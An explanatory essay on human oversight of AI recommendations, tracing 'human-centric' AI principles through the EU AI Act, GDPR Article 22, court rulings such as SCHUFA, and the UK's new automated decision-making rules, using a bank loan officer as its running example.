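# Human oversight of AI recommendations and the enforceability of anthropocentric AI principles

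## What do anthropocentric AI principles ask for?

Anthropocentric AI principles are policies, guidelines and legal provisions based on the idea that artificial intelligence should serve people and that a person should make the decisions that seriously affect other people's lives. English texts mostly call them "human-centric". Governments and international bodies have written many such documents since 2019, and they usually allow the machine to make recommendations but leave the final decision to a person. Whether anyone can enforce this arrangement depends on exactly what it requires, and of whom.

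A bank might use AI to assess loan applications. The system scores an applicant's income, debts and payment history, then advises an employee to refuse the loan. This advice is an AI recommendation, an output that a person should consider before deciding. The employee, who is the reviewer, can approve the refusal or reject it and grant the loan. If the system has wrongly counted a year of parental leave as a year without work, she can notice the error only if she opens the file. Yet the bank's records may look the same whether she opened it or clicked "approve" after four seconds.

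If the bank had sent the letter with no employee involved, the refusal would have been a solely automated decision, meaning a decision about a person in which no human took a meaningful part. EU data protection law restricts such decisions when they seriously affect someone, so the employee's involvement matters legally as well as practically. Her role is called human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines this as at least one person monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene.

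Her presence alone does little to show that a person is making the decision, though. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. If the employee accepts the refusal mainly because the machine produced it, the EDPS considers the process automated in effect, though it expressly offers no legal interpretation. It therefore advises any organisation whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to start by presuming that the system is deciding by itself.

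### Where the label comes from

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) set the pattern in Europe. An independent group of experts wrote the guidelines and revised them after more than 500 comments on a first draft. The group listed seven requirements, starting with "human agency and oversight". On the same day, the Commission issued its own policy paper on the guidelines, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which explains "human-centric" by calling AI "not an end in itself, but a tool that has to serve people".

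A month later the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD's *AI principles*, which its members updated in 2024, include "human-centred values" and call for safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". In 2021 UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, in which they accepted that people may hand over control in limited contexts but held that ultimate responsibility stays with humans. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. In September 2025 Italy's parliament put the term "anthropocentric" into law. Article 1 of Law 132, in the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), promotes the use of AI "in una dimensione antropocentrica".

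"Antropocentrica" and "human-centric" have the same meaning for legal purposes. Burelli (2026), in *Commento all'art. 1*, a legal commentary on the Italian statute, points out that the Italian version of the EU's 2024 AI Act already uses "antropocentrica e affidabile" for "human-centric and trustworthy", and that the Italian legislature was echoing that wording. In environmental philosophy, "anthropocentric" describes the view that only human beings matter morally. The legal term does not have that meaning. Under the Commission's 2019 paper, a human-centric approach has to consider AI's effects on the environment and on "other sentient beings".

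The label "anthropocentric" is too broad. Of the seven European requirements, only the first is directly about a person's control over the machine; the others cover matters like cybersecurity, privacy and discrimination. In *Human-Centric AI*, a policy brief for the G20 governments, Casalone, Floridi and colleagues (2021) advised states to treat AI as a support for human decisions and never as a replacement. They also conceded "some divergence about what human-centric AI means in practice", which understates the problem. A bank could encrypt its customers' data, publish a fairness report, have a machine refuse every loan, and still claim to meet several of the seven requirements.

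### Three demands, and who owes them

Anthropocentric AI is a broad label, but its core is three demands about decisions. Official texts tend to combine these demands, although different people have to meet each one.

The first is that a person decides, which is a demand on the organisation that sets up the process. The bank has to send refusals to somebody with the power to overturn them. Two arrangements are common. With a human in the loop, a person approves each decision before it takes effect, as the loan officer does. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. For example, refusals go out automatically, and a supervisor halts the system when refusals in one district suddenly double. In the second arrangement, it is hard to say that a person decided any particular applicant's case, because the supervisor decided only to let the system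 run.

Usage varies, and *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes the lack of a well-defined meaning as a recognised problem. The European Commission extended "on the loop" to include human intervention while engineers are still designing the system. It also added a third position, "human-in-command", for whoever decides whether and when to use the system; at the bank, that would be the board. The Commission remarked that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". In its policy paper, which did much to spread the label, it asked instead for more testing and stricter governance where people can exercise less oversight over a system. It also allowed these requirements to vary with the possible harm, which is smaller for a bad book suggestion than for a missed cancer.

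The second demand falls on the reviewer herself, who should think critically. She should ask what the score is based on, compare it with the file and be prepared to disagree. The founding texts contain little detail about this. The Commission wanted developers, suppliers and users of AI to apply the guidelines. The OECD addresses "AI actors", its term for the organisations and individuals with an active role in an AI system's life, including those who operate it. A loan officer might fall under either description, but she would find nothing in either text about how critically she has to think.

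The EDPS gets closer by adopting four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a way to override the system, enough information to evaluate its output, the agency to act on her own judgement, and what these researchers call "fitting intentions", a real commitment to reducing risk while considering the interests of everyone affected. The last condition most clearly separates thinking critically from merely being able to. A loan officer whose bonus depends on how many files she closes may have the override, the information and the authority, but no intention of using them.

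The third demand is that the institution make the other two possible. This falls on the employer, who controls time, training, workload and what happens to staff who disagree with the system's recommendations. It also falls partly on the provider, the company that develops the system and designs the screen that shows those recommendations. The EDPS says explicitly that individual operators should not carry the whole burden. The OECD recommends that governments help by equipping people with the skills to use AI effectively.

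Poland's public employment offices met the first demand but not the third. Between 2014 and 2019 they used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Client advisers had formal authority to change the category, so on paper a person decided every case. According to the EDPS, they also had excessive workloads, insufficient training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. It would be odd to blame advisers for failing to think critically when their managers discouraged or prohibited them from acting on their own judgment.

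There are two main reasons to require a human reviewer, and either can apply without the other. The first is safety. The international lawyer Daniele Amoroso (2025) argues in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?* that people and AI systems fail in different ways, so a person can catch errors that the system cannot flag for itself. He attributes the difference to a "semantic gap", by which he says AI systems detect statistical patterns without understanding what their inputs and outputs mean. That claim is disputed, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because a second check is useful whenever its mistakes differ from those of the first.

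The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whom the EDPS quotes at length, described a more serious difficulty in 1983. Organisations install automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure that it is doing the job well. If the bank's system predicts default better than its loan officers do, some of their corrections will introduce errors. The safety argument therefore depends on evidence about which errors reviewers catch.

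The other answer is that people should be in charge, whatever the error rate. Burelli cites the Italian government's impact assessment of the bill, which describes the anthropocentric aim as placing human self-determination at the centre of every activity that involves AI. Casalone and colleagues add that machines are not moral agents and that responsibility has to stay with people. Disappointing experimental results weaken these reasons less than they weaken the safety argument. But these reasons may not justify a review that consists of a four-second click, since it is hard to see whose self-determination a reviewer protects by approving a refusal she has not read.

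### Principle, duty, enforceable duty

A principle states an aim, such as "AI should support human agency", and an organisation can disregard it without breaking any law. A legal duty requires someone to do something, and failing to do it is a breach. But many legal duties are impossible to enforce. A duty is enforceable when it specifies who owes it, someone can detect a breach, and a breach has consequences.

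The 2019 guidelines belong in the first category. The European Commission stated that they "do not create any new legal obligations". *Recital 27* in the preamble to the EU AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also describes the seven principles as "non-binding" and contrasts them with the Act's own "legally binding requirements".

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence shows how easily a duty can shrink back into a principle. Amoroso traces human oversight through its drafts. In December 2021 the preparatory committee wanted, as a minimum for the public sector, a mandatory right to human review of decisions that an AI system had taken or informed. The first draft, in June 2022, contained such a right. By July 2023 the negotiators had removed it and kept only a weaker promise that people could, where appropriate, deal with a human being instead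 of a machine. By December 2023 that was gone too, and only a bracketed phrase about the importance of human review remained. The final text has neither the right nor the phrase. Article 15 requires "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" when an AI system significantly affects human rights, but doesn't specify them.

The negotiators met behind closed doors, so the reasons are known partly from secondhand reports. Amoroso cites accounts that the United States, which took part without being a member of the Council, opposed any binding language on human involvement. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly unanimously but unsuccessfully asked for human review to be restored.

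Human oversight remains in the treaty's Explanatory Report, where the drafters wrote that effective guarantees "should, for instance, include human oversight". Amoroso reads "should" as indicating a preferred method rather than an obligation, and he is surely right, since the Council of Europe (2024) states at the start of the report that it is not an authoritative interpretation. He argues that a duty can still arise from human rights law, which already obliges states to take positive steps to protect people's rights. Where AI decisions endanger those rights, human oversight may be one of the steps. This argument is plausible, but the duty would fall on the state, and an applicant refused by a bank would still need another rule that binds the bank.

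The treaty itself does little to fill that gap. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI and human rights, and counted 21 signatories in June 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, but at the end of that month Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, the Dutch government's register for the treaty, listed only the European Union's. When it ratified, the EU declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to private companies through the AI Act, so a private bank in the EU would have to look to that Act for its obligations.

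Putting a principle into a statute does not turn it into a duty either. Article 1 of Italy's law includes the word "antropocentrica", but Article 3 rules out any new obligations for AI systems beyond those in the EU AI Act. Burelli concludes that Article 1 adds no new objectives in substance and works as a general clause that guides the interpretation of the rules after it. That is of some use to a judge, but an inspector at the bank could not tell from Article 1 what to look for.

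Each part of the test can fail separately. "Human oversight should be ensured" does not identify who must ensure it. The OECD makes AI actors accountable "based on their roles", which in the loan case could mean the software company, the bank, the head of lending or the loan officer, and each can claim that another is responsible. If a legislature orders the loan officer to examine every recommendation carefully, someone owes the duty, but careful and careless approvals leave identical records, so a regulator cannot detect a breach to penalise it. If the bank also logs which documents she opens and for how long, the log may show that she opened none. The duty still fails the third part of the test if that leads to no fine, no compensation and no fresh decision for the applicant.

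The three demands fare quite differently under this test. An inspector can check the bank's software to see whether a person had to approve each refusal. Caseloads, training hours and instructions to staff are also recorded. Critical thinking is harder to check because it happens in the reviewer's head, and the other two demands serve no purpose without it.

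## What does the EU AI Act require, and of whom?

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. The Act turns part of the anthropocentric principle into legal duties for two parties, backed by fines. The provider that develops an AI system must build it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer that uses the system must assign a competent person to oversee it. No provision requires that person to think about a recommendation before accepting it. Nearly all of these duties apply only to high-risk systems, which have a use on the Act's list or a safety role in certain products.

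### Does a human reviewer change the risk class?

The list, in Annex III, covers eight areas, including employment, education, policing and essential services. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, so it includes the bank's loan system. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), such a system is high-risk even if it only gives advice and an employee makes the decision, because human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Classification depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system, and a reviewer doesn't change that purpose. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a legal blog post, also says there is "NO human-in-the-loop exemption".

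A reviewer can still indirectly affect whether a system is exempt. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The way people will use the system can help to show that its task fits one of these categories. Software that sorts visa documents into fixed folders could qualify, for example, but not if it also labels some of them "less useful". Once a system makes a specific recommendation about a case, the European Commission considers that it plays "a decisive role in the assessment or the decision", even though a person makes the final decision.

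The loan system would not qualify for the exemption anyway, because credit scoring is profiling, and the exemption never covers profiling. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things like someone's economic situation or reliability.

The Commission also excludes systems for leisure and travel loans from the high-risk class, because it does not regard those loans as essential services. It leaves out systems that assess only companies and systems whose main purpose is to detect fraud as well. But a system sold for both mortgages and holiday loans is high-risk. Providers first assess for themselves whether their system is high-risk. If they claim an Article 6(3) exemption, they must document it and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed to abolish that registration, according to the law firm Cooley, but Parliament and the member states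 kept it in a simpler form.

One exemption from the high-risk class sets a more demanding standard for human review than any of the Act's oversight rules. A system that flags odd patterns in a teacher's past grading, for example, qualifies only if nobody changes a grade without "proper human review". The Commission explains that this review should be "meaningful and comprehensive" and should consider both the system's result and what the first assessor considered. A loan officer using a high-risk system has no equivalent definition to follow.

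All this is still draft guidance. The European Commission states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission plans to adopt them before the high-risk rules take effect, but *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* (Slaughter and May, 2026) notes that it has no formal timetable for doing so.

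### What the provider has to build

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, first requires that high-risk systems be designed so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when people use the system as intended and when they misuse it in ways the provider could reasonably foresee.

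The provider can meet this requirement in two ways, separately or together. It can build a measure into the system, such as a screen that shows the "approve" button only after the loan officer has opened the applicant's file. Or it can identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a limit on how many files an officer handles in a day. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

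Paragraph 4 then lists what the provider must enable reviewers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies. The loan officer might need to know that the developers had few examples of applicants who took parental leave.
- Remain aware of automation bias. The Act mentions it by name, particularly for systems that give recommendations to people who decide.
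- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 62 could be a probability of repayment or a rank among this month's applicants, and the officer should know which.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in the system's operation, or stop it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

Each item on this list is something the overseer must be able to do. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that Article 8 makes the provider responsible for meeting this whole group of requirements. The provider must therefore enable the loan officer to disregard a bad score, but Article 14 does not oblige her to look for one. The wording on automation bias is especially weak. It requires only that she be able to "remain aware" of the bias, which a warning on the screen might achieve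 even if she goes on accepting every recommendation.

The word "effectively" allows a stricter reading. If reviewers in practice catch almost none of a system's mistakes, it is hard to argue that anyone can oversee it effectively, whatever controls it has. The reference to foreseeable misuse also supports this reading. If the provider's instructions tell the officer to read the file first, approving a recommendation without reading it is misuse, and few kinds of misuse are easier to foresee.

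The two readings lead to very different tests. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A provider can use a checklist to confirm that the override button exists, but it needs an experiment to find out whether loan officers press it at the right moments. "Effectively" favours the experiment, but "as appropriate and proportionate" lets a provider argue that the checklist is enough. For credit scoring, the provider also makes the first choice of test, because Article 43 of the Act has it check its own system before selling it, with no outside body involved.

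Even a conscientious provider may lack the information that reviewers need. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with the developers and compliance staff of an Italian bank, examined AI recruitment tools built on another company's general-purpose language model. The company selling the tool is responsible for its compliance but may not be able to get the necessary technical details from the model's developer. The deployer then lacks those details too and may struggle to oversee the tool. The study is a legal analysis with a worked example and did not measure how reviewers performed, but the same problem applies to lending. If the bank's supplier does not know how the underlying model treats career breaks, it cannot explain that to the loan officer.

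### Two people for a face match

Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, typically by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only case in which the Act fixes how many people must check an output.

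This rule is far easier to enforce than the general one. An authority can check whether two people verified a result, because Article 12 requires these systems to log who they were. The rule doesn't guarantee careful verification. Two guards can accept the system's match after a glance at the photograph, and the second may agree mainly because the first did.

The requirement also has a large exception. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum wherever it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border forces are obvious users of this technology, and a wrong match can lead to an arrest, so the exception can remove the second check in the cases where an error would most harm an innocent person.

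### What the deployer owes

The bank's main duty, under Article 26(2), is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The commentary *EU AI Act human oversight* notes that the Commission's 2021 proposal was less extensive than the final law.

The most useful terms here are "authority" and "support". An employment office whose managers prohibited overrides, as some in Poland did, would have trouble arguing that its advisers had the necessary authority, however good its software was. Workload is less clear, because Article 26 sets no maximum number of files or minimum time for each, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An inspector who thinks 200 loan files a day is too many would have to persuade a court that staff with that caseload lack the "necessary support".

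Article 26 comes closest to requiring actual review where it says that deployers must take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system according to the provider's instructions. If the instructions require reviewers to read the file before accepting a refusal, a bank that lets its staff skip the file may be in breach. Whether the duty requires review therefore depends largely on what the provider writes. Providers have some reason to write demanding instructions, since these shift responsibility to their customers, but customers may prefer a product marketed as delivering fast decisions.

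Deployers must also keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control those logs. Banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires. But the detailed list of log contents in Article 12 applies only to remote biometric identification. For a loan system, the Act does not specify that the log must identify the reviewer or record how long she had the file open.

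Before first using the system, the bank must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. That article covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone using AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The bank must describe whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it and what will happen if things go wrong. It must then notify the authority of the results. This helps enforcement because an inspector can later compare the bank's description with what its loan officers do.

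The bank must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. After a refusal, Article 86 entitles them to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't entitle them to a new decision. The explanation might show an applicant that the system counted a year of parental leave as a year without work. The bank could struggle to explain the decision if its loan officer never looked at the reasons for it.

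The AI literacy duty in Article 4 has the widest reach because it applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, high-risk or not. The 2026 amendments weakened this duty. The original text required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Recital 8 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, describes the new duty as taking measures "to support the development of AI literacy". The legislators reasoned that a strict obligation did not suit every organisation and burdened small companies in particular.

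The recital plainly keeps providers and deployers under an obligation, although the law firm Cooley presents the change as a shift towards the Commission and member states, which now have to support and facilitate companies' efforts. Another firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), reads the recital as keeping companies under an obligation but stresses that no specific outcome is required. A bank could therefore comply by running a course that leaves its loan officers no better at judging a score. For high-risk systems, the stronger requirement for competence and training in Article 26(2) still applies.

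### When the duties start

The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the requirements described above. The high-risk rules for listed uses, including lending and hiring, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The AI literacy duty has applied since 2 February 2025.

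The European Union gave two main reasons for the delay. Technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies that should supervise and certify high-risk systems. Without the delay, companies would have had to prove that they complied before anyone had settled how they should do so.

For the loan case, the treatment of older systems may matter more than the new date. Systems placed on the market before 2 December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cooley adds that this exemption applies by type and model, so a provider that has lawfully sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards, as long as the design stays materially the same. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unmodified, but those for private banks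 have no such final date.

A bank that buys its scoring system in 2027 could use it for years without having any obligations to its loan officers under Article 26(2). If a redesign of the reviewers' screen counted as a significant change, the bank would also have a reason not to improve human oversight this way, because doing so would bring the system under the Act's oversight rules.

### A standard in draft

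A provider unsure what Article 14 requires would normally turn to a harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers do not have to follow one, but if a standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal and a system conforms to the standard, authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

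The Commission asked for these standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard, on providers' quality management, and were still developing the others.

The standard on human oversight is one of those still unfinished. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published the draft, prEN 18229-3, as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) in August and invited comments until 7 October. Its contents list includes separate clauses on how a reviewer disregards, overrides and reverses an output, and others on overload, training material and the independence of the people who check biometric matches. Another clause is headed "Testing for automation bias". If the final version requires such testing, that would favour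 the stricter reading of Article 14, because a provider can't test for automation bias just by confirming that a system has an override button.

The standard will be less help to employers. DIN describes it as intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Those are mostly providers, while deployers set caseloads and decide how to treat staff who disagree with the system. A separate part of the same series covers logging, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed that part as open for consultation until 20 August 2026. In the meantime, organisations can use national guidance on Article 14, such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

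### Who can fine whom

Article 99 sets the maximum fines. A provider that breaches its obligations for high-risk systems, including Article 14, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a deployer that breaches Article 26, so a bank with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. The highest fines, up to €35 million or 7%, apply to practices that the Act bans outright. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, and Orrick reports that the 2026 amendments extended tailored caps to somewhat larger firms with fewer than 750 employees.

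In the 2024 text, the fine of up to €15 million does not apply to breaches of the provisions on AI literacy, the fundamental rights impact assessment or the right to an explanation. Any penalty for those breaches depends on each member state's rules. Member states also decide how far their authorities can fine public bodies, so a public employment office that ignored Article 26(2) might face no fine.

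National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises some systems directly, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Even if that were true of the loan system, it would generally stay with national authorities, because the amendments leave financial institutions' AI to them, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

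Suppose the bank starts using a newly developed system in January 2028, and the loan officer approves a refusal after four seconds without opening the file. If the screen gave her no usable explanation of the score and no way to reject it, the authority could pursue the provider under Article 14. If the bank never trained her, or reprimanded colleagues who overrode the system, the authority could pursue the bank under Article 26(2).

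She may have had a clear screen, good training and a reasonable caseload, and still accepted the recommendation without reading the file because it was late on a Friday. In that case, the provider enabled her to review the recommendation, and the bank assigned a competent person with authority and support. The regulator's best remaining argument would be that the bank did too little to make its staff follow the provider's instructions, assuming those instructions told her to read the file. She herself would not have breached the Act. The applicant could ask for an explanation, but a right to have a person decide the case again would have to come from elsewhere, most obviously Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Whether Article 22 applies depends on whether a four-second click counts as human involvement.

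## When does a person's involvement count in law?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person state their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene. If a bank's system misread an applicant's parental leave and refused her credit, she could therefore insist that somebody look at her file, but only if the refusal was solely automated.

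If the bank adds an employee who has to click "approve", the decision is no longer "solely" automated on a literal reading, even if she spends only four seconds on it. The bank has an incentive to do this because it would escape both the restriction and the safeguards. In testimony on openparliament.ca, an expert witness told Canadian members of parliament that organisations use such reviewers to evade legal rules. The witness called this "quasi-automation" and described someone looking over the result for three to five seconds. This was the witness's impression, not a measurement.

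### Why a token reviewer does not count

Europe's data protection authorities responded with joint guidelines that read a condition into Article 22. They warned that an organisation cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, took the same position in 2019, while the EU regulation still applied in the UK. It advised that reviewers should not routinely apply a recommendation and that they need the "authority and competence" to go against it.

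The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). It warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. Frequent agreement alone doesn't prove that a loan officer is rubber-stamping, because a careful officer will agree with the bank's system most of the time if it is accurate.

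The Amsterdam Court of Appeal used similar reasoning in April 2023, although guidelines do not bind judges. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and it argued that employees had reviewed the cases. The court held that the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation paper by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives examples of how a reviewer can help by considering something the system did not. In one, an algorithm reads a misplaced comma as a suspiciously large sum and signals fraud, where a person would see a typing error. In another, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, when the worker had been at the dentist. If the reviewer has no room to decide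 whether other information is relevant, the authority thinks the decision may still be solely automated. That would be a problem for a bank that shows its loan officers only a score.

The authority also describes reviewers who have the information but can't easily use it. A recruiter might think after an interview that a candidate lacks leadership qualities, then doubt this because software gave the candidate's cover letter a 9. The score is easier to defend than the recruiter's impression. In another example, a firm that assesses claims for insurers tells its reviewers not to favour policyholders too often. This instruction settles much of the outcome in advance, even though the reviewers may read every page.

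The authority says its paper is not a checklist, and it acknowledges that reviewers can bring biases that an algorithm lacks. It published the finished guidelines in July 2025, according to the Dutch government news page *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (Digital Government, 2025). The guidelines can matter a great deal because, in earlier advice, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that public bodies may let software select people for closer examination without a specific law, provided that they have dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand and that meaningful human review follows. Public bodies lose that justification if the review is a formality.

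### When the score is the decision

The most important judgment on Article 22, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), focuses on how much the machine's output determines the result, and much less on what the reviewer did. Lawyers usually call this ruling by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) SCHUFA, after the German credit agency in the case. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked the agency how it had calculated the score. The agency explained the method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it had decided nothing, because the lender made the decision.

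According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that Article 22 covers credit refusals. The dispute was over whether a score is a decision. The court held that it is if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

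The court was worried that Article 22 could be circumvented. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would escape the article because it had merely prepared that decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, so OQ could not have got an explanation from either. In the passages that Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes, the court relied on the fact that a low score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal. The court also settled an older dispute about whether individuals must invoke Article 22 for it to apply. According to the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, they need not, because the article is a prohibition in principle.

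SCHUFA narrows the gap considerably, but it is uncertain how far. The court relied on the referring German court's finding that lenders drew strongly on the scores, and it set no threshold of its own. The ruling seems to cover a lender that refuses 98% of people with low scores, but it is less clear whether it covers one that refuses 70%. The case also concerned a score from an outside agency, whereas the bank in the running example operates the scoring system itself and also makes the decision. Under a Dutch government reading of the judgment, published by the upper house of parliament (Eerste Kamer, 2025), Article 22 applies when the outcome depends mainly on an automatically generated score, even if a human takes the final decision. On that reading, Article 22 would apply to the bank despite the loan officer's four-second click, and perhaps even if the officer took longer.

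In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) on what people can find out about such decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough. One option is to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. If the credit agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The loan applicant could learn from such an explanation that a year of parental leave had lowered her score. But the right covers automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22, so a bank that passes off its reviewer's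 involvement as meaningful also avoids this duty to explain.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a package of digital reforms. The change would have let organisations rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. Opponents, including the digital rights network EDRi, saw this as weakening a key safeguard. It might also have made nominal reviewers less attractive, since a bank that can lawfully automate its refusals has less reason to present them as human decisions.

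Member states seem to have rejected the proposed changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU's presidency circulated its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) in February, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the changes appeared to have been dropped. The presidency was still revising the wider package in May, when it issued the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Until the Council and Parliament agree on a text, the existing Article 22 applies.

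### The British test

The UK has gone further than the Commission proposed. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have replaced the old Article 22. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The regulators' word "meaningful" is therefore now in statute, but Parliament barely defined it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the organisation reached the decision by profiling. The equivalent rule for the police, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), has the same wording. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations that declare whether particular kinds of involvement are meaningful, so a future government could close the gap or widen it without a new Act.

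For most personal data, solely automated decisions are now lawful in Britain as long as the organisation provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records, remain restricted under Article 22B. The ICO describes the reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog).

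A token reviewer therefore helps an organisation escape a prohibition in the EU, but in Britain she mostly helps it avoid the safeguards. The result can be perverse, because an applicant refused by a machine can demand that a person intervene, but Article 22C gives no such right to an applicant refused by a tired official who looked at the file but judged it badly.

The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year, but the ICO's page, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), still presents the text as a draft. The guidance is also meant to inform a statutory code of practice. Under the draft, reviewers should be trained to understand a system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. People who design or configure a system do not count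 as reviewers, because they work before there is any applicant to decide about.

### What the ICO found in recruitment

On the same day, the ICO reported on more than 30 employers that had discussed their recruitment tools with it between March 2025 and January 2026. Most described the tools as decision support, with hiring managers seeing each candidate's score on a dashboard and choosing who would go through to the next stage. The ICO concluded that many of these employers were nevertheless likely to be making solely automated decisions.

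In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager uses a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. Although she can open everyone's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, in practice she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated.

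A manager using the same tool on the same afternoon can therefore be meaningfully involved in hiring the successful candidate but not involved at all in rejecting the others. The law applies to each decision separately, so an employer can't rely on the attention the manager paid to the candidates she liked. The rejected candidates got the least attention, although they most needed someone to notice a mistake. Employers must now either give every candidate meaningful review or provide the Article 22C safeguards.

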